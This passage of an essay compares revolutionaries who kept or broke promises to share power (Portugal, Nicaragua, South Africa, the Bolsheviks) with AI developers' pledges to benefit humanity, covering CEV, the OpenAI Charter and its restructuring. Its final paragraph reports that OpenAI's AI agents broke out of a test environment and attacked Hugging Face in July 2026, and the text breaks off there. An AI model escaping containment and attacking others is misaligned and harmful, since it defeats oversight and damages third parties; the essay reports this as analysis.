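The officers nevertheless held the vote exactly a year after the coup, and about nine in ten eligible voters took part. Some officers had urged undecided voters to cast blank ballots, hoping to count these as support for the movement, but only about 7% of ballots were blank or spoiled. The Socialists won 38%, a centre-right party 26% and the Communists, whom the radical officers favoured, less than 13%.

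The radicals now faced the same choice as Lenin in January 1918, and for a while they seemed likely to choose as he had. The prime minister, General Vasco Gonçalves, governed with Communist support and paid little attention to the election result. In November striking building workers besieged the assembly for more than a day, and the authorities did not drive them off. But the army had split. Moderate officers had published a manifesto against the radicals in August and forced Gonçalves out soon afterwards. When radical paratroopers seized several air bases on 25 November, units loyal to the moderates defeated them within about a day.

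So other officers stopped the radicals, helped by the election, which had shown how few voters the radicals had and given the Socialists a claim to speak for the country. The Catholic Church and the small farmers of the north were also hostile to the Communists, and Western governments supported the moderate parties with money and advice. The assembly finished its constitution in April 1976, and voters elected a parliament the same month. The winning officers kept some power until 1982 through the Council of the Revolution, which could rule on whether laws were constitutional.

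### The Sandinistas, 1990, and Ortega's return

Nicaragua's Sandinistas overthrew the Somoza family's dictatorship in July 1979. Their leader, Daniel Ortega, won a presidential election in 1984 that the main opposition alliance boycotted. By the end of the decade the country was exhausted. The United States had armed the contra rebels and cut off trade, inflation had passed 30,000% in 1988, and Soviet aid was shrinking. As part of a regional peace plan, Ortega agreed to hold an election in February 1990 with thousands of foreign observers present.

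Ortega expected to win the election. Treisman lists it among rulers' mistakes and quotes a reporter who described Ortega calmly writing his acceptance speech as the polling stations closed. Violeta Chamorro, a newspaper publisher who led a coalition of fourteen parties, beat him by about 55% to 41%. He conceded the next morning.

Nobody inside Nicaragua could have removed Ortega by force, since the Sandinistas ran the army and the police. But the contras had not yet disarmed, and cancelling the election result in front of the observers would have meant more war and no foreign money. Levitsky points out in the Democracy Paradox interview that Nicaragua, unlike Cuba or Vietnam, still had an independent church and private businesses, which gave a weak-looking opposition the means to campaign.

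Losing the election was also bearable for the Sandinistas. Ortega's brother Humberto stayed on as head of the army until 1995. In their last weeks in office, the Sandinistas passed laws that gave their supporters title to houses and land, and some leaders profited greatly from them. The party remained the largest in the country, and Ortega promised to "govern from below".

He won the presidency back in November 2006 with 38% of the vote. That was enough because a deal he made with a rival party leader in 2000 had changed the electoral law, allowing a candidate to win outright with 35% and a five-point lead. This time he stayed in power. The Supreme Court, which his party's judges controlled, let him stand again, and in 2014 his majority in the National Assembly removed the limit on terms. More than 300 people died in the protests of 2018, most of them killed by police and armed government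 supporters. Before the 2021 election, the police arrested seven people who hoped to run against him. A new constitution made his wife co-president in 2025.

Ortega accepted defeat in 1990 but jailed his rivals in 2021. He may have changed since 1990, but so had his situation. By 2021 his family or party controlled the courts, the electoral authority, the assembly and the police, and no rebel army was based across the border.

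### South Africa's African National Congress

The African National Congress (ANC) led the fight against apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule. Its armed wing never came near defeating the army, but the government could not restore order, and from 1990 the two sides negotiated. Treisman thinks this is the one case that "very probably" fits the theory that ruling elites accept elections and some redistribution because they fear revolution.

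The negotiations limited the ANC's power before it had won an election. The interim constitution of 1993 gave minority parties seats in the cabinet, set up a constitutional court, and laid down principles that the final constitution had to follow. In the election of April 1994 the ANC won 62.6% of the vote and 252 of 400 seats, fifteen short of the two-thirds it needed to write that constitution alone. Nelson Mandela, who became president, wrote in his memoirs that he was relieved by the shortfall. When the elected assembly produced a text in 1996, the court sent it back for changes, and the assembly made them.

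At first, the old regime's soldiers, police and officials, who were still in their posts, could have stopped the ANC from taking more power. Big business could have moved its money abroad. Later, the ANC was checked by courts, newspapers, trade unions and rival parties, most of which had existed before 1994. Mandela stepped down after one term. The constitutional court ruled against President Jacob Zuma in 2016 and sent him to prison for contempt in 2021, after he had left office.

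The ANC had some of the habits of a vanguard. From the late 1990s its committees recommended loyal members for posts across the state, a practice similar to the Soviet lists, and a judicial inquiry found this unconstitutional in 2022. But the ANC did not have the Soviet party's monopoly, so people it had not appointed could still expose it and vote against it. In May 2024 its share of the vote fell to 40%. It accepted the result and formed a coalition with several rivals, including the largest opposition party. That is good evidence that it will share power, but it has not yet had to leave national government.

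### The conditions that recur

Setting the four winners beside the Bolsheviks shows roughly what the exceptions had in common:

| | Armed force the winners did not control | Independent organisations | What they stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1783 | State militias | Elected state assemblies | Very little |
| Portuguese radicals, 1975 | Moderate army units | Parties, the Church, farmers | Their policies and, for some, their commands |
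| Sandinistas, 1990 | The contras | The Church, private business | The government, but not the army or the party |
| ANC, from 1994 | The old army and police, at first | Courts, unions, press, business | A majority, and possibly office |
| Bolsheviks, January 1918 | White and foreign armies, none in the capital | Rival parties and unions, with few armed supporters | Power and, as they saw it, their lives |

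**Somebody else could resist by force** in all four cases, which fits Levitsky and Way's finding that rulers who build their own army and police are very hard to remove. But the Bolsheviks faced more armed opponents than any other movement in the table, and fighting them hardened the regime. Armed rivals seem to help when they would accept a settlement that lets the winners live and compete, as the moderate Portuguese officers did. Four cases chosen for their good outcomes cannot prove this, but the larger studies make it more believable.

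**Independent organisations survived the victory.** The evidence for this condition is probably the strongest, because several kinds of evidence agree. Levitsky and Way found more opposition where a church, mosque network or union movement survived the revolution intact. The figures on non-violent campaigns also support it, since such campaigns depend on groups that the leadership doesn't control. Independent organisations don't guarantee a handover, however. Algeria's mosques helped to produce a mass opposition in the early 1990s, but the army cancelled the election that the opposition was about to win.

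**Those who gave up power had committed to votes or limits before they knew they would lose.** Ortega and Pinochet agreed to votes they expected to win, and the ANC accepted limits before it had a majority. Treisman's data suggest that this is common, although he cannot tell how often rulers misjudge an election and then ignore the result. Such a commitment seems to need one of the other conditions as well, because the Bolsheviks made one and still kept power.

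**Losing was tolerable.** Rulers who expect prison or death if they lose power have strong reason to fight on. This explanation is plausible and fits all four cases, but none of the statistics here tests it directly. Making defeat tolerable also has a drawback. The Sandinistas kept their party, property and friends in the courts after losing power in 1990, which later helped Ortega regain power and keep it.

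**The leader was willing to go.** The best examples are Washington, who refused a third term, and Mandela, who left after one. But they are weak evidence that willingness mattered, because both men worked under limits that would have made it hard to stay for life. A leader's record is also a poor guide to what he will do later. Ortega left quietly in 1990, but he returned to the presidency in 2007 and has held on to power since.

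## Intention, circumstance, organisation or incentive

Several things could explain why Ortega gave up power once and later refused to. Perhaps he never cared about elections, or years of conflict hardened him. Perhaps any party like his ends up holding on to power, or by 2021 there was nobody left who could punish him. Historians and political scientists have offered versions of all these explanations for the Bolsheviks, and the Russian evidence is detailed enough to test them. Power may also have changed what the leaders sincerely believed.

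### The historians' dispute

Richard Pipes argued in *The Russian Revolution* (1990) that Lenin never meant to share power. On his account, October was a coup by a small group whose leader treated politics as warfare, so the promises to the soviets and the Assembly were tactics. Martin Malia reached a similar conclusion in *The Soviet Tragedy* (1994) without supposing that anyone lied. He thought the Bolsheviks sincerely wanted socialism, which for them meant abolishing private property, profit and the market. People keep trading and acquiring property unless stopped, so the project needed a party that controlled everyone. If Malia is right, the Bolsheviks could not have kept their promise of self-government, because it conflicted with socialism as they understood it, which they wanted more.

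Alexander Rabinowitch blamed circumstances for the dictatorship. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), a study of Petrograd in 1917, he found that the party was open to new members, full of argument and fairly responsive to workers and soldiers. In *The Bolsheviks in Power* (2007), which follows the city through the next year, he concluded that the leaders had no blueprint for a dictatorship and improvised one while they struggled to survive. Stephen Cohen, the biographer of the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin, put more weight on the civil war, which he thought gave the party military habits of command. He also stressed that the 1920s were much milder than the 1930s, and argued that Bukharin's policy of patience with the peasants was a real alternative to Stalin's.

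These historians are partly answering different questions. Pipes and Malia mainly ask why one party ruled alone, while Cohen mainly asks why that led to Stalin's terror. A reader could accept that the Bolsheviks chose dictatorship in 1918 and still doubt that the terror of 1937 was inevitable.

A third group of writers thinks that neither Lenin's aims nor the war mattered much, because any such organisation would have drifted the same way. Michels's iron law implies something like this. The anarchist McKay (2023) goes further in *The Bureaucracy in Exile*, saying that the party's social position inevitably corrupted it. He quotes Trotsky arguing in the spring of 1918 that a workers' government could not be at odds with the workers, just as a union's officials could not be at odds with its members. McKay replies that trade union history is full of committees betraying their members.

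### What victory does to a promise

The incentive explanation requires neither bad motives nor drift. Suppose a leader has promised to share power with his allies. Sharing is worth 60 to him and ruling alone is worth 100, minus a penalty that depends on what his allies can do if he breaks the promise. While he is still fighting, they can desert him, which lowers the value of ruling alone by 50, to 50, so he does better to keep the promise. After he has won, they can do little more than complain, which lowers it by only 10, to 90, so he does better to break it.

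| | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Before victory | 60 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| After victory | 60 | 100 − 10 = 90 |

He keeps his promise before victory and breaks it afterwards, although what he wants hasn't changed. With these numbers, he breaks it whenever the penalty is below 40.

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, apply this reasoning to rulers who make concessions to rebels. In June 1381 an army of English peasants occupied London, and Richard II agreed to abolish serfdom and let them rent land at fourpence an acre. Once they had gone home, he declared that promises made under threat did not count, and the authorities executed many of the surviving leaders. In October 1905 strikes and mutinies forced Nicholas II to promise Russians civil liberties and a parliament with a veto over new laws. After the country calmed down,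 but before the parliament met, he added an upper chamber and appointed half of it himself. He dissolved the elected chamber within three months of its opening.

In ordinary business a court can enforce a promise, but a government controls the courts. The powerful can therefore make a political promise believable only by giving some of their power to the people they made it to. Acemoglu and Robinson compare this to handing over a postdated cheque, which the trader can cash whether or not the customer still wants to pay. A revolutionary party makes its promises before it takes power, whereas Richard and Nicholas were already on the throne, but once the party wins, its followers are just as unable to enforce what they were promised.

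People sometimes fight for a leader who will be free to cheat them. Acemoglu and Robinson think they do so because they are often unsure whether a promise will hold, and gamble on it. The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues instead that successful leaders win support by letting their supporters keep some power over them.

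In Myerson's model, a ruler collects the revenue of an island until a challenger defeats him in battle, and he needs captains to fight for him. In his worked example the revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each rival has 30 captains. The ruler's best plan before a battle is to promise 30 captains 2.5 a year each, which uses up 75 of his 90. Once he has won, his choices look like this:

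| After the victory | Value to the ruler |
|---|---|
| He pays all 30 captains | 100 |
| He cuts the force to about 23, with the captains' knowledge | 108.6 |
| He pays nobody, and the captains can only refuse to fight next time | 360 |
| He pays nobody, and the captains can depose him at once | 0 |

The problem is in the third row, where the threat of desertion in some future battle is too weak to stop him keeping the whole 90 for several years. The captains can foresee this, so they won't fight for him. He can recruit them only if they form what Myerson calls a strong court, a group who talk to one another and can remove him if he cheats any of them.

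This explains how a leader can make credible promises to his own lieutenants, but it offers everyone else much less assurance. Myerson points out that the leader can cheat people the court regards as outsiders without losing anyone's trust. He adds that supporters might treat a breach of the constitution as a betrayal of themselves, especially if the leader has kept proclaiming his loyalty to it. Lenin had proclaimed his support for the Constituent Assembly for months, but hardly anyone on the soviets' Central Executive Committee voted against closing it. He had made his promise to the whole country, and the people who could have enforced it did not think he had cheated them.

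Stalin fits the model badly, since he killed much of his own court. Myerson treats such tyrants as exceptions, possible only when early supporters misjudge the leader they are backing. That describes Zinoviev and Kamenev fairly well. But a theory that assumes people foresee the consequences of their choices needs to explain the most important case in which they didn't, not just classify it as an exception.

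Some laboratory evidence supports the general idea. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, had people bargain over policies under different rules about which promises they could bind themselves to keep. Groups with more ways to commit themselves reached better results, even when they had to redistribute power to do so. But players with little ability to commit still cooperated more than the theory predicted, so some people keep their word when nothing forces them to, at least for small sums of money.

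### Whether power changes what people believe

The leader in the calculation wants the same things before and after victory, but many people have thought that real leaders change. The best-known statement of this view comes from the historian Lord Acton, who wrote in a letter of April 1887 that power tends to corrupt (Econlib, *The Acton-Creighton Correspondence*). He was arguing with another historian about how to judge popes and kings, and thought that any presumption should be against the powerful and grow with their power.

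Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, suggested a mechanism in two essays from October 2008. The first, *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, starts from evolution. Among our ancestors, a man who gained power and used it to favour himself and his children would have left more descendants. He could hardly have won support by announcing this plan, and people are imperfect liars. So evolution may have favoured people who honestly believed that the current leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed new ones, but who, without expecting it, came to enjoy power and believe they deserved its rewards once they were in charge.

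In the second essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued that if our brains are "corrupted hardware", a person's feeling that it would be best for everyone if they took over is weak evidence that it would be. He proposed the rule that, for the good of the tribe, one should not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe. This is sensible for people who know that their judgement fails in a predictable direction, though it sounds contradictory. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI would not need the rule, because the flaw is a biological adaptation that would not appear in software by itself.

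The evolutionary story is speculative. Yudkowsky acknowledged that some readers would call it a just-so story, and that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from getting far above the rest. The story also predicts the wrong temptations for the early Bolsheviks. Lenin lived modestly, had no children, and did not use the state to enrich his relatives. A commenter on a later repost of the first essay suggested a simpler mechanism, in which rulers think their ideas are good because the people around them say so. This fits a party that treated criticism as a sign of hostile class influence, and it does not depend on claims about our ancestors.

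Psychologists have tried to observe the change directly, with mixed results. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students assigned to be guards began mistreating the "prisoners" within days. But in 2019 the researcher Thibault Le Texier reported from the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards, so the study shows very little about power itself.

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember having power over someone and others to remember being in someone else's power. Then they had everyone draw a letter E on their own forehead. About a third of the first group drew it so that it read correctly to themselves rather than to someone facing them, compared with about an eighth of the second group. This seemed to show that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a replication project, repeated one of the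 2006 experiments with roughly 3,000 people and did not find the effect.

Studies that give people actual power over money look somewhat better. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how to divide payments between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice more often took options that enriched them and shrank the group's total. Participants who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. But Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish only if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and made the others less selfish. Both studies used small stakes and lasted hours or weeks, so we can learn little from them about how a decade in the Kremlin changes a leader.

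The historical evidence for changed judgement is at least as good. Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, has pointed out that Soviet leaders talked in private much as they did in public, which suggests that they believed what they said. Trotsky's view of party rule changed as he gained and lost power. Self-interest could explain that too, but he was already losing to Stalin when he told the party that nobody could be right against it, and a man looking after his own interests would not have said so.

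The historian Simon Pirani, whom McKay quotes, found that the letters in which Trotsky first protested about the party's "unhealthy regime" in 1923 also supported police action against two small groups of dissident communists. Trotsky told party members that they had a duty to report such groups.

### Before, during and after the civil war

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about timing. Full-scale civil war lasted from the end of May 1918 to November 1920.

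| Explanation | Before full-scale war | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Restrictions begin at once | They never really loosen | They stay |
| Circumstance | They grow only as danger grows | They rise and fall with the fighting | They lapse |
| Organisation | Slow drift | Faster drift as the staff grows | Drift continues |
| Incentive | Leaders break promises to people who can't retaliate | They treat useful allies well | They drop allies they no longer need |
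| Changed judgement | Little change | Leaders grow surer of themselves | They sincerely defend what they once opposed |

On 9 November 1917, two days after the rising, the Bolshevik government gave itself the power to close hostile newspapers and promised to repeal the measure once public life returned to normal. On 11 November the railway workers' union threatened to stop the trains unless the socialist parties formed a joint government. Troops loyal to Alexander Kerensky, the prime minister the Bolsheviks had overthrown, were then approaching Petrograd. The Bolshevik Central Committee met without Lenin and Trotsky and agreed to negotiate.

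The next day the Bolsheviks' forces stopped Kerensky's troops outside the city. On 14 November Lenin told the committee that the talks should have served only as cover for military operations, and the party hardened its terms. The other socialist parties had made themselves easier to refuse by at first demanding a government without Lenin or Trotsky. Five members of the Central Committee, including Kamenev and Zinoviev, resigned in protest on 17 November. Several commissars also resigned, warning that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only by political terror.

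Lenin's remark is very good evidence for Pipes's explanation, at least as it applies to Lenin. The resignations are equally good evidence for Rabinowitch's, because they show that much of the leadership had expected to share power and thought it still could. The order of events also fits the incentive explanation, since the party negotiated while it was in danger and stopped once the danger had passed.

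A defender of the circumstance explanation can fairly reply that Russia was at war with Germany and short of food well before May 1918. But the Bolsheviks overturned soviet elections they had lost in Yaroslavl and elsewhere that April, after the peace with Germany. On 23 April Lenin told the Moscow soviet that the civil war was, in the main, over. He was wrong, but leaders respond to the danger they see, and he thought the party had won.

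During the civil war, the circumstance explanation does best. McKay says repression did not follow the phases of the war, but the government twice loosened it when the danger eased, which is hard to explain if the leaders simply wanted to crush everyone. The incentive explanation does worse than one might expect. It predicts that the Bolsheviks would treat other socialists best when they most needed help, but mass arrests increased again in 1919 as the White armies advanced.

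The simple circumstance explanation fails because the government arrested the Menshevik leaders and banned factions after it had won the war. Cohen's version is more plausible, since habits learned in a war can outlast it. But habit better explains why the leaders kept old restrictions than why they added new ones. It also doesn't explain why they abandoned one wartime habit, seizing grain, in the same month that they banned factions.

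Incentives explain that contrast well. The Bolsheviks gave the peasants a concession because they could rebel and stop growing food. They imprisoned the Mensheviks, who had no army and few ways to hurt anyone. Malia's defenders can reply that the party was retreating temporarily on the economy and needed a firm hold on power to resume the advance, which it did in 1929. That is plausible for Russia, but Iran's clerics and the French Convention also broke promises about who would rule, without any plan to abolish the market.

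Organisation explains the growth of appointments better than anything else, but the Bolsheviks acted deliberately when they closed the Constituent Assembly ten weeks after taking power. The Sandinistas were also a vanguard party, and they left office when they lost the 1990 election, so McKay's "inevitably" is too strong.

The weakest explanations are that the whole party was lying from the start and that any such party must end this way. Incentive is the strongest explanation overall, but ideology is also needed to explain the early period, and the war to explain 1918 and 1919. Changed judgement is plausible for the later years, but it is hard to separate from self-interest. The incentive explanation has an unfair advantage, though, because anyone can look back and choose a penalty that would account for what happened. It is worth much only when we can see beforehand who could retaliate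 and who couldn't, as we can with the railwaymen, the peasants and the Mensheviks.

### How much a leader's sincerity is worth

If Pipes was right about Lenin, the remedy is to pick leaders who mean what they say, but it is hard to tell them from insincere leaders in time. If breaking a promise also hurts a leader's conscience, keeping it is still worth 60 in the earlier calculation.

| Cost to his conscience | Breaking it before victory | Breaking it after victory | What he does after victory |
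|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | Breaks it |
| 20 | 30 | 70 | Breaks it |
| 35 | 15 | 55 | Keeps it |

All three leaders keep the promise before victory, so you can't tell from a good record up to that point which kind of leader you have. The second leader is sincere in any ordinary sense, but he still breaks his word. Sincerity makes a leader keep his promise only if his aversion to breaking it outweighs what he can gain after victory, which here means an aversion of more than 30.

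Sincere belief in a cause can make a leader break his promise to share power sooner. Suppose he thinks sharing power would betray the people, so he values it at only 40. He values breaking the promise before victory at 50, so he breaks it even while his allies can still punish him, whereas a cynic would have waited. Malia's argument roughly implies this about the Bolsheviks, and it may be part of the reason they closed the Assembly so early. Anyone choosing a leader should therefore care less about whether he believes in the cause than about what he would do if the people he serves voted against it.

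The other explanations also limit what choosing a good leader can achieve. If war and collapse drive leaders to dictatorship, a sincere leader needs emergency rules that he accepted before the emergency began. If organisations drift from their original aims, the leader's character matters less than whether his officials can lose their posts. If power changes judgement, a leader who passes every test today may sincerely reject his promise in ten years and regard the change as learning from experience. Yudkowsky's rule against seizing power is useful to someone who already distrusts himself, but a leader who trusts his own judgement needs it more and is less likely to apply it.

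The incentive explanation leads to the most practical advice, which is to keep the penalty for breaking the promise high after victory. In the calculation, a penalty above 40 is enough to make even the leader with no conscience keep his promise, though the leader who thinks sharing power is a betrayal needs one above 60. Someone must also be able to impose the penalty. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain autocrats only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and leaves the leader less control over power and resources. But those elites would mainly protect their own share, as Myerson's captains do. A promise to everyone is safe only if some of the people who can remove the leader answer to the public.

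## What AI developers have promised everyone, and what became of it

Several AI developers have promised to build advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity, and two of them have given a separate body some power over who sits on their boards. None has come close to the dominance that the Bolsheviks had by 1921. Their record can therefore show how companies treat such promises when they need money and have rivals, but not what one of them would do once it had beaten the others.

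### Why promise to include everyone?

A company might promise to benefit everyone because its founders mean it, or because it helps to recruit staff. Yudkowsky (2004) set out a strategic reason in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, long before today's AI companies existed. He assumed that the first AI far more capable than people would largely decide the future, and asked what its builders should have it do. He had revolutions in mind, and wrote that most successful ones then fail at "being nice".

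Yudkowsky's answer starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone at once. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those wishes agree.

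Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it would leave a question open if people's wishes about it were too hard to predict. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, since people's better-informed selves might first want a different system.

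He gave two main reasons for including everyone. One is fairness, because the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger say than anyone else. The other is to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's design. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who worried about their own mistakes, and asked what advice they would give an American atheist building the same thing. They couldn't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. The best advice he might accept is to look beyond his present opinions and include the whole world, which gives the al-Qaeda programmers a reason to do the same.

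A small calculation shows how this could also make development safer. Two evenly matched projects are competing, and a good outcome is worth 100 in total. Either can skip some safety tests, which raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to 60% but adds a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

| | Runs the tests | Skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps everything | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.95 × 0.6 × 100 = 57 |
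| Winner shares equally | 50 | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 |

A project does better to skip the tests if the winner keeps everything, and to run them if the winner shares. But the second row assumes that each project trusts the other. Suppose a project intends to share but thinks its rival is only 50% likely to:

- runs the tests: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 25 = 37.5
- skips the tests: 0.95 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25) = 38

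The developer now skips the tests again, even though its own promise is sincere. Developers who all promise to serve humanity can therefore still race one another if each trusts itself more than the others.

People might also disagree about what counts as including everyone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, compares CEV to an experiment that two scientists accept as fair although they expect different results. A commenter on the page replies that people won't even agree on how much weight each person should get. Someone rich may want weight to follow present influence, and someone with many children may want future generations to count. Equal weights would also sharply reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to resist. This is a good objection to the claim that inclusion prevents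 conflict, but it doesn't affect the argument from fairness.

The method of combining people's wishes can also go badly wrong. Thomas Cederborg, another critic, considered a version in which people bargain over the future and a lottery picks a dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. For the others, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand everything in return for not doing harm. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out starting from such a lottery.

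CEV is supposed to keep the programmers from being tempted to take over, but they may need to review the result before the AI acts on it, and they could then override whatever they dislike. Arbital suggests a fallback in case most people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be monstrous. The result could be vetoed based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, and the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if they had the power. The precaution is understandable, but it gives the builders' side a veto that nobody else has.

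Yudkowsky recognized this danger in politicians, writing that nobody should believe one who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. He thought an AI might be different because it could understand the person far better than any politician does. But someone would still have to decide whether the AI's understanding was good enough.

### The missions and the OpenAI Charter

No leading developer has promised to build CEV, but three of them share its inclusive aim. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the missions from the companies' documents and compares their legal structures. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry.

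| | Stated aim | Legal form | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| Anthropic | To "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust has the right to choose a majority |
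| Google DeepMind | To "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company | Alphabet's shareholders |

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The directors can usually favour the shareholders without breaking the law.

OpenAI has made the most detailed promises. Its 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the Charter, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that it is obliged to put humanity's interests before its own. It also promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers.

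OpenAI's most unusual promise is to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. This is far more specific than "benefit humanity", and it would directly address the race in the calculation above. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust its main competitor.

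OpenAI's later statements leave the status of this promise unclear. New principles it published in April 2026 left the clause out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared successive versions of the statement in OpenAI's official filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut several sentences down to one, which no longer mentions safety. This change is probably less serious than it looks, because the remaining sentence closely follows the Charter, which has a whole section on safety.

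### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said they had believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. Sam Altman, one of the founders and later its chief executive, went further in 2017, saying, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition of OpenAI's critics, quotes the remark.

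In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm because it needed far more money for computing power and staff than donors were likely to give. OpenAI had already warned in its Charter that the mission would take substantial resources. It capped what investors could earn and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit, which kept control of the business and was to govern any AGI. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the for-profit arm as a means of financing the original goal, so these critics object mainly to what happened to that arm later.

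On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal the dismissal had put at risk. Altman was back in five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

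OpenAI describes this as a personal quarrel. The law firm it hired to review the episode concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman, that it had not acted out of concern about safety or finances, and that his conduct had not required his removal. But *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, suggests the outcome shows that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its first commitments. Fan and Nguyen, in another law article, call the episode a "management coup".

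Both sides could be right. The board may have made a poor decision and explained it badly, but the episode still showed that it could not enforce a decision that the staff and the main investor opposed. A board like that offers the public little protection in the cases that matter most, where the public's interests differ from those of the staff and the investor.

### The restructuring of October 2025

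In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control altogether. The business would become a PBC, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI operates and is incorporated, it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The two officials eventually agreed not to object, in return for twenty concessions. Not For Private Gain compared the result, completed on 28 October 2025, with what came before:

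| | 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing | Appointing directors, and approving safety and security decisions |
| Does it govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Clause on helping a rival | In force | Not mentioned | Kept, with the rest of the Charter |
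| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

OpenAI presented the change as part of its "continuous evolution" towards the mission. It argued mainly that the nonprofit would control the new company and, by owning a large part of it, have much more to spend. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

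The critics called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. They most regretted that the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI, since keeping AGI out of private hands had been a central reason for having a nonprofit. They also pointed out that the nonprofit, which is supposed to stop dangerous releases, stands to gain a great deal from fast growth, because it gets the extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

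OpenAI's strongest concession is that the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can stop it from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. But OpenAI has not published exactly which decisions count as "safety and security". The Charter's clause about helping a rival is also weaker than it looks in the table, because the company adopted the Charter as its principles but did not make it legally binding by writing it into its certificate of incorporation.

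### One group of people on two boards

The nonprofit's main power over the company is to appoint and remove its directors, but almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. At first the only exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The attorneys general required one more within a year, and on 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, says this meets the minimum, because two of the eleven directors now sit only on the nonprofit's board. The other nine sit on both boards, so they are responsible for overseeing themselves.

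The attorneys general tried to manage this with annual training on the directors' separate duties, and the company's board must have a majority of independent members, though the board itself decides who counts as independent. The campaigners also cite court filings showing that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The stakes aren't evidence that he influenced any of those deals, but OpenAI promised in its Charter to minimise such conflicts.

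The consumer group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit a "rubber stamp" for the company. The best evidence against that is Kolter's court testimony that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but pointed out that the public does not know which models the committee delayed, or why.

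The committee faced a much harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain lists a series of decisions that someone might have questioned at the time:

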